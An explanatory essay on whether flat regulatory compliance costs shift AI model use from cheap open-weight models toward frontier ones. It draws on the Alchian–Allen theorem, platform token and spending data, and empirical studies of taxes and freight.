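# Do flat compliance costs on AI models favour frontier models over cheap open-weight ones?

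## The question, the market and the kinds of charge

A flat compliance cost is a charge that a regulation places on a product regardless of its price, usually as an audit, licence or registration fee. When a flat charge adds the same sum to each unit of a cheap and an expensive grade of a good, the expensive grade becomes relatively cheaper and its share of purchases tends to rise. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect. If it applies to AI models, flat costs would move some use from cheap models to expensive ones.

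Suppose a regulator requires a $1 million audit of every AI model on the market. Suppose also that a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, costs $10 per million tokens, and an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, costs $1. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and sellers measure and price the use of language models by the token. What would happen to the two models' shares of use after the audits?

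The case resembles Alchian and Allen's in that both models face the same $1 million charge. But because the regulator charges per model while buyers pay per token, how much of that charge reaches a buyer's price depends on who sells each model and how much of it they sell.

### Who earns money from a model

The developer of a closed model, the firm that trained it, keeps the parameters private and sells access. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models work this way. The developer sets the terms, and nobody can resell the model without its consent. Revenue above the cost of running the model can help pay for training and any audit.

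The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, and any firm with suitable hardware can then act as a host, running the model and selling access to it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, names Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI as hosts and thinks the large cloud companies probably have a major share of this business too (*How big is the open model economy today?*, 2026). OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers reach many models through a single connection, reports that its number of hosts and other model providers grew from 78 to 131 over the year (*State of AI 2026*, 2026). Several hosts often compete to serve the same model, which pushes its price down toward the cost of running it.

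The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing when a host sells access to it, because a permissive licence requires no royalty. Some licences, however, restrict commercial use (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, also sell access themselves, in competition with the hosts. A developer with few sales could therefore have to pay for an audit of its model. If the hosts had to pay instead, the regulator would have to decide whether twelve hosts of one model owe the fee once between them or once each.

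The deployer usually picks the model, rather than the developer or the host. The deployer is the firm that builds the model into a product or process and pays for the tokens.

Open-weight models are not always cheap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader in September 2026, at 60% of the price. A buyer choosing between those two faces a relative price (the more expensive model's price divided by the cheaper one's) of about 1.7, far below 10. Closed developers also sell cheap models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported on traffic through a gateway run by Vercel, a web application host. In mid-September, OpenAI's small models Luna and Nano processed more than twice as many tokens there as its larger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, for about a ninth of the spending. The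 larger pair therefore cost at least 18 times as much per token. A flat charge could move buyers between two closed models from the same company. The rest of the discussion compares the frontier model with the cheap open-weight one because people argue about that pair, but the arithmetic depends only on the prices.

### Prices and shares of use

For *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected the list prices of 318 models on OpenRouter in March 2026. Prices ranged from one cent to $150 per million input tokens. Input tokens are the text a buyer sends, and output tokens, the text the model produces, usually cost more. Du sorted the models by input price into a flagship tier above $5, an economy tier below $0.50, and a middle tier.

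Buyers pay less than list prices suggest, largely because of agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. An agent sends the same instructions and files at each step, and sellers discount text they have already processed and stored in a cache. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token. According to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenRouter's study, the average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. OpenRouter attributes 33% of the fall to reuse of cached text and 28% to buyers moving to cheaper open-weight models. The rest came partly from a growing proportion of input tokens and lower launch prices for new models, so the 84% drop does not mean that any particular model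 became 84% cheaper.

Open-weight models now process most of the tokens on both OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway, which is a recent change. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that they processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 and described the balance as an equilibrium at roughly 30%. OpenRouter's later count shows a rise from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later.

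The open-weight share on Vercel started lower and climbed just as fast. It was 7% in December 2025, according to Gillin. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports a rise from 11% in April to 29% in June, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives 36% for July. The share was 56% in August. On 19 October, the German technology site heise online reported in *Vercel-Index* (2026) that it had passed 70% for the first time.

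Open-weight models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. On Vercel's gateway in August, open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens but only an estimated 14% of spending, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Anthropic alone received 64% of spending. Open-weight models can therefore be accurately described as ahead or marginal in the same month, depending on whether one counts tokens or dollars.

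Dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives a rough measure of its average price relative to the platform's. For Vercel in August, this was 86/44, or 1.95, for the closed models and 14/56, or 0.25, for the open-weight ones, so the closed models cost about eight times as much per token on average.

| Platform and month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price ÷ open-weight price | Source |
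|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | 29% | under 4% | about 10 or more | Vercel |
| Vercel, July | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 | Vercel |
| Vercel, August | 56% | 14% | about 8 | Kitson |
| OpenRouter, November | 73–78% | just over 25% | about 8 to 10 | OpenRouter |

So the illustrative ratio of ten to one is about right as an average. The closed group includes small models like Luna, so the gap between a frontier model and a cheap open-weight one is probably wider. The illustrative prices are far too high, though. If OpenRouter's November shares held for paid tokens at the $0.14 average, a million closed-model tokens would cost a little under 50 cents and a million open-weight tokens about 5 cents. A flat charge that looks small beside $10 can therefore be many times the open-weight price.

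Neither platform represents the whole market, and OpenRouter acknowledges this about itself. People use gateways partly to compare and swap models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most buyers. The figures leave out companies that contract directly with OpenAI, ChatGPT subscribers, and firms that run downloaded weights on their own machines. Lambert calls the existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and has not seen Amazon or Microsoft break down their cloud usage by type of model. The missing usage is large. Lambert reports that Fireworks announced in early November that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone. That is more than 280 trillion a week from one part of one host's business, compared with 250 trillion for all of OpenRouter in the last full week of November.

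Token counts also give great weight to agents, whose requests are long. In November, agents' accounts sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in 21% of its requests. Counting customers gives a different result. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway ran an open-weight model in production in June, when such models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens. A few heavy users can change these shares considerably.

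### Four kinds of charge

A regulator could collect money from this market in several ways, and the word "flat" covers three of them.

A per-model fee, such as the $1 million audit, is a fixed sum charged for each model, either once or annually, however much people use the model. Its cost per token therefore depends on volume. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, the most-used model in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* in the week to 7 December 2026, processed 77.8 trillion tokens there that week. Spread over those tokens alone, $1 million is about 1.3 cents per million. For a specialised model with sales of a billion tokens in a year, the same audit would cost $1,000 per million tokens.

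A per-deployment fee is a fixed sum that the deployer, rather than the model's developer, pays for each product or process in which it uses a model. If the fee is $50,000, a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications and to answer customers' letters owes $100,000, whether it uses a frontier model for both, an open-weight model for both or one of each.

A per-unit charge, which economists also call a specific tax, is the same amount on every unit bought. The Alchian–Allen effect involves this kind of charge. A charge of $1 per million tokens raises the frontier model's price from $10 to $11 and the open-weight model's from $1 to $2, so the frontier model goes from costing ten times as much as the open-weight model to five and a half times as much.

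A percentage tax, or ad valorem tax, is not flat in this sense because it rises with the price. At 10%, the prices become $11 and $1.10, so the frontier model still costs ten times as much. No tax is due on a free model, such as the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra that was ninth in the same OpenRouter ranking. Under the per-unit charge, its users would pay $1 per million tokens instead of nothing.

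The figures for the per-unit charge and the percentage tax assume that sellers add the whole charge to their prices. Sellers may pass on less than that, and the share they pass on, which economists call the pass-through, may differ between a closed developer with high margins and a host with low ones.

Some accounts of the Alchian–Allen effect describe the charge as a "lump-sum" tax or cost, meaning a fixed amount on each unit. In the rest of economics, a lump sum is an amount that stays the same however many units anyone buys or sells, which is much closer to the per-model fee. A reader who meets the theorem in the first wording could conclude that a $1 million audit changes relative prices exactly as a charge of one dollar per million tokens does. The audit may have that effect, or it may not change prices at all, and we can't tell which from the theorem alone.

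### What "shift" can mean

The claim that flat costs would shift use toward frontier models is also ambiguous, because use can be measured in tokens or in spending. If deployers buy 20 units of tokens from the frontier model at $10 each and 80 from the open-weight model at $1 each, the frontier model has 20% of tokens and 71% of spending. These shares are not far from those of closed models on OpenRouter.

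Buyers might switch. If 20 units of work move from the open-weight model to the frontier model, the frontier developer's sales double to 40 units and its share of tokens rises to 40%.

Deployers might simply drop some tasks instead of moving them to another model, because the tasks are worth doing at $1 per million tokens but not at $2. If open-weight use falls from 80 units to 30 and frontier use stays at 20, the frontier share is again 40%, but the frontier developer has sold nothing more and total use has halved. Someone looking only at shares could not distinguish this case from the one above.

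Alternatively, the cheap model's developer might withdraw it, or decide not to release the next version, because the fee is more than the model can earn. The frontier share then depends on what else is available. If another open-weight model of similar quality has paid its fee, most of the 80 units may move there and the frontier model may gain very little. If no other cheap model remains, the frontier share is 100%, though its sales could be anything from 20 to 100 units.

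These outcomes would matter to different people. A frontier developer's revenue rises when buyers switch to its models, but not when they just stop using cheap ones. A regulator worried about overseeing widely available weights might welcome a model's withdrawal, but a small firm that depended on the model would regret it. Copies already downloaded would still run after a withdrawal.

### Four views

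There are four views on this question, and they often concern different charges and different outcomes. Some argue that flat charges favour frontier models because a per-unit charge narrows the relative price gap, so buyers choose the frontier model more often. Others answer that a per-model fee doesn't affect buyers' choices, because once a firm has paid for its audit, its cost of serving one more token is unchanged and it has no new reason to raise its price. A third group expects per-model fees to drive cheap models off the market, since a developer that earns little or nothing from its weights cannot recover $1 million at any price buyers would pay. A fourth rejects the premise that the costs are flat, pointing out that present rules put their heaviest duties on frontier models and their developers, which would tilt the market, if at all, toward cheap models.

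## The view that flat charges favour the dearer grade

The economists Armen Alchian and William Allen published the theorem named after them in their 1964 textbook, *University Economics*. Borcherding and Silberberg, in *Shipping the Good Apples Out* (1978), suspect that economists at the University of California, Los Angeles had already been passing it on by word of mouth for years.

Suppose good coffee beans cost $3 a pound where they grow and poor beans cost $1.50. Shipping either kind abroad costs $1 a pound, so foreign buyers pay $4 and $2.50. A pound of good beans costs as much as two pounds of poor ones at home, but only as much as 1.6 pounds abroad. The price gap is still $1.50, but good beans are now cheaper relative to poor ones, so the theorem predicts that they will make up a larger share of purchases abroad than at home.

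Borcherding and Silberberg illustrate the argument with apples. In 1975 a newspaper reader in Seattle complained that shops in Washington, an apple-growing state, sold only small, old-looking fruit. A trade representative blamed cut-price truckers. One of the two economists wrote to the paper with the textbook answer. If good apples cost 10 cents in Washington, poor ones cost 5 cents, and shipping adds 5 cents to each, buyers in the East pay 15 cents for a good apple and 10 cents for a poor one. Good apples are therefore cheaper relative to poor ones in the East, so buyers there have more reason to choose them.

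The argument is that a flat charge lowers the relative price of the more expensive grade, which then changes what people buy. The first step is arithmetic, provided a condition holds, but the second depends on the buyers and can fail.

### When a charge lowers the relative price

Call the prices of the high and low grades pH and pL, with pH the larger, and the charges on them tH and tL. The relative price falls if

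(pH + tH) / (pL + tL) < pH / pL.

Multiplying both sides by pL(pL + tL), which is positive, gives

pL·pH + pL·tH < pH·pL + pH·tL.

The term pL·pH cancels, and dividing what remains by pL·tL leaves

tH / tL < pH / pL.

The same steps work in reverse, so the relative price falls exactly when the ratio of the charges is smaller than the ratio of the prices. In Alchian and Allen's case the charges are equal, so their ratio is 1, which is always below pH/pL.

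The relative price can fall even if the charges aren't equal. If good beans needed better packing and cost $1.50 to ship against $1 for poor ones, foreign buyers would pay $4.50 and $2.50, and the relative price would fall from 2 to 1.8. If the good beans cost $2 to ship, the relative price would stay at 2, because the charge would be the same percentage of both prices. If they cost $2.50, it would rise to 2.2, and the theorem would predict more poor coffee abroad.

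Hummels and Skiba (2003), in *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, an empirical study that borrows the older paper's title, express the condition as an elasticity, β. In their version, the ratio of freight charges, tH/tL, equals the price ratio, pH/pL, raised to the power β, so it is smaller than the price ratio when β is below 1. At β = 0 the charge is the same on every unit. At β = 1 it is a percentage of the price and the effect vanishes, and above 1 the effect reverses. They also point out that the size of the effect depends on the starting price gap. If the cheaper good costs 1, a flat charge of 1 lowers a relative price of 5 to 3, but lowers a relative price of 1.2 only to 1.1. Frontier and cheap open-weight models, with a price ratio of roughly ten to one, are therefore a favourable case for this step.

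The theorem applies to the part of a charge that sellers pass on to buyers. Nesbit (2018), in *Excise Taxation and Product Quality Substitution*, a survey of this literature, describes a model by Razzolini, Shughart and Tollison in which the theorem is guaranteed to hold only under perfect competition and constant costs. In other markets, the dearer grade's relative price can stay the same or rise.

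Hummels and Skiba's formula for a monopolist helps to explain why. If buyers' elasticity is constant, the monopolist applies the same percentage mark-up to every cost, including the new charge. A frontier developer that spends $2 to produce a million tokens and sells them for $10 would raise its price to $15 after a $1 charge. A competitive host selling at its cost of $1 would raise its price to $2. The frontier model's relative price would fall from 10 to 7.5, whereas it would fall to 5.5 if both sellers added exactly $1. If the frontier model cost only $1 to run and still sold for $10, its price would rise to $20 and the relative price would stay at 10. With fixed percentage mark-ups, an equal charge lowers the relative price only if the frontier model costs more to run per token than the cheap one.

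### From relative price to quantities

A fall in the relative price of the dearer grade changes the choice only of buyers who were close to indifferent between the grades. *Consumer Response to Cigarette Excise Tax Changes* (Chiou and Muehlegger, 2014) models this with two grades of cigarette priced at 10 and 8. Each smoker values a low-grade cigarette at some fraction of a high-grade one, and buys the low grade if that fraction is above 8/10, or 0.8. A tax of 2 on each grade raises the threshold to 10/12, or 0.833, so only smokers whose fraction lies between 0.8 and 0.833 switch to the high grade. In the simulation the fractions are spread evenly from 0.7 to 0.9 and one smoker in six switches, but nobody would switch if everyone's fraction were 0.85.

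A deployer can often make up for a weaker model by using more of it, for example by having it try a task several times. If the frontier model costs $10 per million tokens and the cheap model costs $1, the cheap model is the better buy for any task on which it needs fewer than ten tokens to match one frontier token. A flat charge of $1 per million tokens raises the prices to $11 and $2, which lowers that threshold to 5.5. Only tasks that need between 5.5 and ten cheap tokens per frontier token switch to the frontier model. Tasks that the cheap model does equally well in the same number of tokens stay with it even though its price has doubled, and tasks it cannot do at all were already on the frontier model. A large fall in the frontier model's relative price could therefore shift very little use, depending on how many tasks lie in that range.

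This model leaves out the other things a buyer could spend money on, an objection John Gould and Joel Segall raised in the late 1960s. The law of demand describes how purchases of a good change when its price changes relative to others, but a shipping charge raises the prices of both good and poor coffee relative to everything else. If drinkers of good coffee are more willing than drinkers of poor coffee to switch to tea, the proportion of good coffee could fall. Gould and Segall also asked why, if the theorem were true, people went to Maine for the best lobsters and to roadside stands for the best vegetables.

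Borcherding and Silberberg accepted the mathematical point but rejected the examples. They replied that a tourist in Maine has also paid a transport cost, so the theorem predicts that tourists will eat better lobsters than locals do. They knew of no counterexample, such as a visitor who chartered a jet to Maine and then ordered the inferior lobster.

Their answer to the mathematical point was to work out how large the third good's influence would have to be. As the charge rises, the ratio of high-grade to low-grade purchases changes in the direction given by the sign of

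(εHH − εLH)(1/pH − 1/pL) + (εL3 − εH3)/pL.

Here εHH and εLH are the percentage changes in purchases of the high and low grades when the high grade's price rises by 1%, and εH3 and εL3 are the corresponding changes when the price of everything else rises by 1%. When the grades are substitutes, both brackets in the first product are negative, so the product is positive. The last term can have either sign.

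At the coffee prices above, if εHH is −2 and εLH is 1, the first product is (−3) × (1/3 − 2/3), or 1. The last term outweighs this and overturns the result only if εH3 exceeds εL3 by more than 1.5, meaning that good coffee competes much more strongly with tea and everything else than poor coffee does. If the two coffees are closer substitutes, with elasticities of −10 and 8, the difference would have to exceed 9. Borcherding and Silberberg concluded that the theorem does not follow from the law of demand but should usually hold for close substitutes, because two grades that buyers readily swap are unlikely to differ much in how they compete with everything else.

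The Golden Delicious and McIntosh apples in their example probably meet that condition, but two AI models may not. A frontier model may compete with a paid specialist, and a cheap one with an ordinary computer program or with leaving the job undone. If higher token prices moved more work from the frontier model back to specialists than they took away from the cheap model, the frontier model's share would fall.

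Borcherding and Silberberg's formula also uses compensated demand, so it assumes buyers receive enough money to leave them as well off as before the charge. Real buyers usually don't get this money, so a charge makes them poorer as well as changing relative prices. *The Generalized Alchian-Allen Theorem* (Minagawa and Upmann, 2012) adds the missing income effect. For a buyer who owns neither good beforehand, this effect works against the theorem whenever demand for the dear grade rises faster with income than demand for the cheap grade. The effect also grows with the amount bought relative to income, so it hardly matters for apples but may matter a lot for petrol.

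A deployer on a fixed budget faces a similar problem. Buying 20 units of tokens from a frontier model at $10 each and 80 from an open-weight model at $1 each costs $280. With a $1 charge on each unit, the same purchase costs $380. If the deployer still has only $280 and needs 100 units, it has to cut its frontier purchases to about 9 units and buy the other 91 from the open-weight model. The frontier model loses more than half its sales to this customer, even though it has become cheaper relative to the open-weight model. A deployer that pays for any task worth more than its cost has no fixed budget, so it would behave more as the theorem predicts.

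### Tests on freight, cigarettes and petrol

Hummels and Skiba carried out the largest test, using 1994 data on what Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Paraguay, Uruguay and the United States imported from all their trading partners in more than 5,000 product categories. The data did not show grades within a category, so they used the average export price, excluding freight, as a measure of quality. If a country sends better shoes to places that are costly to reach, its average export price per kilogram of shoes should be higher for those places.

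They first found that freight charges rise less than proportionally with the price of the good, with an elasticity of about 0.6. A good ten times as expensive would cost about four times as much to ship, which easily satisfies the tH/tL rule. They then compared the prices that the same exporter charged for the same category in different destinations, using distance and shipment weight to isolate freight differences not caused by the goods' own prices. Average export prices were 80 to 141% higher where freight costs were twice as high. Export prices were lower where tariffs were higher. This also fits the view, because a tariff is a percentage charge that raises the prices of both grades in proportion, making the flat freight charge smaller relative to those prices.

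An exporter with market power might also charge different countries different prices for identical goods. Hummels and Skiba calculated that exporters would have to sell at 34 times their marginal cost for this to explain even their lowest freight estimate. The effect was also strongest in the categories with the widest spread of prices. These findings are good evidence that flat charges can alter the mix of grades, at least where buyers and sellers have had years to settle into a pattern of trade.

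Cigarette taxes are closer to a regulatory charge, since a government adds the same amount to each pack, whether cheap or expensive. Nesbit reports that Russell Sobel and Thomas Garrett compared the market shares of premium and generic brands across American states from 1990 to 1994. The premium share was one percentage point higher for every 3 cents of tax per pack. The average tax of 54 cents had therefore raised the premium share by about 17 points. General sales taxes, which are a percentage of the price, had no statistically significant effect.

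Espinosa and Evans (2013), in *Excise Taxes, Tax Incidence, and the Flight to Quality*, later looked for the shift in more detailed data, supermarket scanner records from 29 states over six years, and did not find it. A one-cent tax increase raised the prices of name-brand and generic cigarettes by one cent each, so name brands became relatively cheaper, but smokers did not move to them. At Sobel and Garrett's rate, a $1 tax increase would have added 33 percentage points to the premium share, which Espinosa and Evans could hardly have missed. Nesbit mentions possible reasons for the difference: by the 2000s taxes were much higher, fewer companies controlled the market and the law restricted advertising more.

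Smokers did react in another way, by buying fewer cartons and more single packs. According to Nesbit, a $1 tax increase cut the cartons' share by about 6 percentage points. The economist Yoram Barzel argued in 1976 that a per-unit tax leaves a product's other qualities untaxed, so buyers look for more of those qualities in each unit. Espinosa and Evans count the convenience of a single pack as one such quality. A deployer facing a charge on tokens could similarly look for a model that finishes the job in fewer tokens, or shorten its instructions, without moving to a more expensive grade.

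Chiou and Muehlegger's evidence suggests that the effect of a tax increase changes over time. In weekly sales from 85 Chicago supermarkets between 1989 and 1996, smokers stocked up on cheap cigarettes before a tax increase and switched from expensive to cheap brands immediately after it. Over the longer term, tax increases were associated with a shift towards expensive brands, although they call this evidence only suggestive. They think smokers at first try to keep smoking the same number, which is easier with cheap cigarettes. A deployer with a fixed workload and a settled budget for the year might likewise switch to cheaper models at first.

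Other evidence concerns only the second step, from relative price to choice. *The choice of discount brand cigarettes*, which used surveys of smokers from 2002 to 2005, found that when the ratio of discount to premium prices rose by 0.1, the probability that a Canadian smoker chose a discount brand fell by 0.08. The same change had no significant effect in the United States. Removing a tax should shift smokers towards lower-quality cigarettes, and Nesbit cites a study by DeCicca, Kenkel and Liu of smokers who bought cigarettes on Indian reservations in New York, where the state has struggled to collect its tax from outsiders. These buyers were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to choose low-quality cigarettes. But people who travel to avoid a tax probably care more about price than most smokers do, so the missing tax may not explain the whole difference.

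The petrol studies have conflicting results. Nesbit's *Excise Taxation and Product Quality* (2007) found that premium petrol gained market share when per-gallon taxes rose. His later survey puts the gain at 1.6 percentage points for a 10-cent tax increase, with regular petrol losing about as much. Coats, Pecquet and Taylor compared sales of premium and regular petrol with the ratio of their prices and found "moderate evidence" that a lower relative price raises premium's share. But the 2007 study also found that percentage taxes raised premium's share, which the theorem does not predict. Something other than relative prices may have influenced drivers' choices or which states chose high taxes.

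Lawson and Raymer (2006), in *Testing the Alchian-Allen Theorem*, found a contrary result in seven years of daily sales, though only at one petrol station. When petrol prices rose overall, drivers moved from premium to mid-grade, and the share of regular did not change. Minagawa and Upmann think the income effect could explain such conflicts, since petrol takes up enough of some drivers' budgets that a price rise makes them feel poorer.

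This evidence supports the claim that a flat charge makes the dearer grade relatively cheaper more strongly than the claim that buyers then switch to it. Espinosa and Evans's smokers faced the change in relative price that the theorem requires but did not respond to it. AI models differ more in price than brands of cigarettes or grades of petrol, and Hummels and Skiba's results suggest that a wider price gap strengthens the effect. It is a separate question whether deployers can change models as freely as importers can change their mix of shoes.

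### Dearer computing as the flat charge

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the theorem to AI while interviewing Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The chips that all models need were getting more expensive to rent, and Dwarkesh Patel suggested that this worked like a shipping charge on every model. A buyer who has to pay a lot for computing anyway might as well pay slightly more for the best model, so developers of the best models could charge higher margins.

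Dylan Patel agreed and gave an example in which the price of an hour on an Nvidia Hopper chip rises from $2 to $3. In that hour the chip can produce one million tokens from Opus, a large Anthropic model, or two million from the smaller Sonnet. He concluded that the price gap between the two had shrunk.

On those figures, Opus has not become cheaper relative to Sonnet. The chip time for a million tokens has risen from $2 to $3 for Opus and from $1 to $1.50 for Sonnet. Opus still costs twice as much, and the gap has grown from $1 to $1.50. Opus uses twice as much chip time per token, so its cost rose by twice as many dollars. The rise in chip prices therefore acts here like a percentage tax, adding 50% to the cost of each model.

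The relative price can fall once the models sell for more than their computing costs. If Opus sold for $10 and Sonnet for $2, computing would be 20% of the price of Opus and 50% of the price of Sonnet. Adding $1 to the price of Opus and 50 cents to the price of Sonnet brings them to $11 and $2.50, so the relative price drops from 5 to 4.4. A rise in chip rent adds to each price in proportion to the chip time used, so tH/tL equals the ratio of computing costs. That ratio is below pH/pL exactly when computing makes up a smaller share of the more expensive model's price than of the cheaper one's. The following table uses invented prices and the same rise in chip rent.

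| Large and small model before | Computing's share of each price | Large and small model after | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 and $1 | 100% and 100% | $3 and $1.50 | stays at 2 |
| $10 and $2 | 20% and 50% | $11 and $2.50 | falls from 5 to 4.4 |
| $6 and $4 | 33% and 25% | $7 and $4.50 | rises from 1.5 to 1.56 |

Dwarkesh Patel's version works better with two models that need the same chip time, one slightly better and sold at a higher margin, because the rise in rent then adds the same charge to both, as in the apple example. If both use $2 of computing per million tokens and sell for $4 and $3, a rise in rent that adds $1 to each takes the prices to $5 and $4. The better model then sells for 1.25 times the price of the other, down from 1.33 times.

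All of these falls in relative price assume that developers keep their margins constant in dollars. If Anthropic instead kept selling Opus at five times its computing cost and Sonnet at twice its computing cost, their prices would rise from $10 and $2 to $15 and $3, and the relative price would stay at 5. Dylan Patel expected model developers' margins to rise a lot during 2026, because they were short of capacity and would have to raise prices to turn customers away. A higher margin on the frontier model raises its relative price, which works against the shift that he and Dwarkesh Patel were describing.

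In the same conversation, Dylan Patel made a rough estimate, based on press reports of Anthropic's gross margin, that $60 billion of additional revenue would require about $40 billion of computing. That is two-thirds of the price, averaged over all of Anthropic's models. Hosts of open-weight models probably have thinner margins. If computing were 90% of a host's price, a 50% rise in computing costs would raise the price of a frontier model from $10 to $13.33 per million tokens and that of an open-weight model from $1 to $1.45. The frontier model would then cost 9.2 times as much as the open-weight model, down from 10 times. A flat charge of $1 per million tokens would lower that ratio to 5.5, so a rise in computing costs favours frontier models much less than a flat charge does, even if margins stay constant in dollars.

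Long contracts complicate this further, because a rise in chip rents reaches sellers at different times. Dylan Patel said that most of OpenAI's computing came on five-year deals, while some smaller cloud companies had tended to sign shorter ones. A host whose contract is about to expire will soon pay the new rent, while a frontier developer with years left on its contract keeps paying the old rent on the capacity it already has. If both set their prices by what they pay, the cheap model's price would rise first, and the frontier model's relative price would fall for as long as the old contracts lasted.

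Dylan Patel said that "all of the volumes are on the best models today" as evidence that buyers were already choosing quality. In the spring, this was roughly true of closed models compared with open-weight ones on Vercel's gateway, but by the autumn open-weight models were processing most of the tokens there and on OpenRouter. Better and cheaper open-weight models were arriving throughout the year, so the reversal does not isolate the effect of chip prices. Still, if more expensive computing pushed buyers towards the best models, that effect was weaker on these platforms than the combined effect of whatever pushed them towards open-weight models.

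### What a regulatory charge would need

Freight, cigarette taxes and chip rents all rise with each pound, pack or token bought. The theorem applies to a compliance cost only if that cost also rises with each unit bought, as it would under a tax on tokens or a requirement that a person check each output. It does not apply to a fee owed once per model, however large the fee is.

The charge also has to be similar across grades, though the tH/tL rule allows a large difference when prices are far apart. If the frontier model costs $10 per million tokens and the cheap one costs $1, a regulator could add charges of $9 and $1 respectively, and the relative price would still fall slightly, from 10 to 9.5. Rules that look harsher on frontier models could therefore favour them. The limit is much lower for two models priced as closely as the closed leader and the best open model in Mozilla's comparison,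 where a charge on the leader more than about 1.7 times the open model's would raise the relative price.

The change in relative price depends on how large the charge is compared with the cheap model's price. OpenRouter's November figures imply prices of roughly 50 cents and 5 cents per million tokens, a ratio of 10. A charge of a tenth of a cent per million tokens would lower that ratio only to about 9.8, while a charge of 5 cents would lower it to 5.5.

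Compliance can also change the product, whereas shipping is assumed to leave it unchanged. Nesbit describes John Umbeck's argument that the theorem applies only when the charge adds nothing the buyer values. It therefore doesn't cover a restaurant's service charge, which buys the diner cooking and table service. Nor would it cover the cost of checking each output if the checks catch errors. The cheap model probably makes more errors, so checking could improve it more than it improves the frontier model. Some deployers might then choose the cheap model for work they would not have trusted it with before.

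## The view that a fee per model leaves the choice unchanged

If $10 was the most profitable price for the frontier model before a $1 million audit, it still is afterwards, and hosts can still run the open-weight model for $1. The relative price therefore stays at 10. On this view, developers pay the fee out of their profits and don't pass it on to buyers.

### Why the fee drops out of the pricing decision

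In *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, Marshall considered a gas company with a monopoly in its town. The company makes its largest profit, £20,000 a year, by charging 30 pence per thousand cubic feet. Marshall compared a tax of £10,000 a year, however much gas the company sells, with a tax of 2 pence on every thousand cubic feet.

| Price per thousand cubic feet | Profit with no tax | Profit after a fixed £10,000 tax | Profit after a tax of 2 pence per thousand cubic feet |
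|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pence | £19,500 | £9,500 | £8,666 |
| 30 pence | £20,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 31 pence | £19,250 | £9,250 | £10,083 |

The fixed tax lowers the profit in every row by £10,000, so 30 pence is still the best price. The other tax falls when the company sells less gas, which makes 31 pence more profitable than 30.

In symbols, a seller that charges p, spends c on each unit and sells q(p) units makes a profit of

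(p − c)·q(p) − F

after a fixed fee F. The fee is the same at every price, so the price that maximises the first term also maximises the whole. A charge of t per unit changes the first term to (p − c − t)·q(p), and the best price then depends on t. The seller doesn't have to be a monopolist. The argument also holds for a seller with rivals, provided that the fee doesn't drive any of them out or change how they compete.

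The European Commission reasons in a similar way about firms that have been overcharged for their inputs. According to Simmons & Simmons' *European Commission adopts Passing-on Guidelines*, a firm is less likely to pass an overcharge on to its customers, at least in the short run, if the overcharge affects its fixed costs.

The case is even stronger for many open-weight models. If the developer owes the fee and its licence requires no royalty, the developer has no price to raise. The hosts face the same costs as before, so they have no reason to change their prices. The developer could demand a royalty on its next model, which would be a per-unit charge if it applied to every token. It could also stop releasing models, but the lump-sum argument covers only sellers that stay in the market.

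### A fixed cost that cancels

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, obtain a similar result for a fixed cost that the deployer pays. In their model, which they revised in November 2026, a developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, which adapts it for its own application. In a second period, another developer offers an alternative. They built the model to study how open developers choose to make their AI models, but in an appendix they add an amount a per unit of use and a fixed amount F in each period the deployer operates. The deployer pays both whichever developer it uses.

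The deployer earns θ per unit of use and pays the supplier a fee of w per unit. Adapting the application to quality Q costs cQ²/D, where D is larger for a model that is easier to adapt. Use rises one for one with quality, so the deployer's profit is

(θ − a − w)Q − cQ²/D − F.

The best choice of Q is D(θ − a − w)/2c, which leaves a profit of

D(θ − a − w)²/4c − F.

The deployer chooses a supplier by comparing this profit for the two models. F appears in both, so it cancels, and the deployer makes the same choice whether F is zero or large.

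A large enough F can still stop the deployer from operating at all. Xu and colleagues exclude that case with a participation condition, F < (θ − a − wH)²/4c, where wH is the higher of the two fees a supplier may charge. In one of their examples, θ is 5, c is 1, wH is 2.25 and F is 0.2. If a is zero, the limit on F is about 1.89, so F could be nine times as large and still meet the condition.

The per-unit cost does not cancel, and it can favour the cheaper supplier, which is the opposite of the Alchian–Allen prediction. Suppose that, with the same θ and c, one supplier charges 2.25 for a model with a D of 3 and another charges 0.5 for a model with a D of 1. Before subtracting F, the deployer makes 5.67 with the first and 5.06 with the second. If the per-unit cost a rises from zero to 0.5, those profits fall to 3.80 and 4.00, and the deployer switches to the cheaper supplier. The deployer's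 revenue per unit is fixed, so its margin is thinner with the dearer supplier, and the same added cost is a larger proportion of that margin. Xu and colleagues don't present this case, because their two suppliers charge the same fee when they compete, but it follows from their profit formula.

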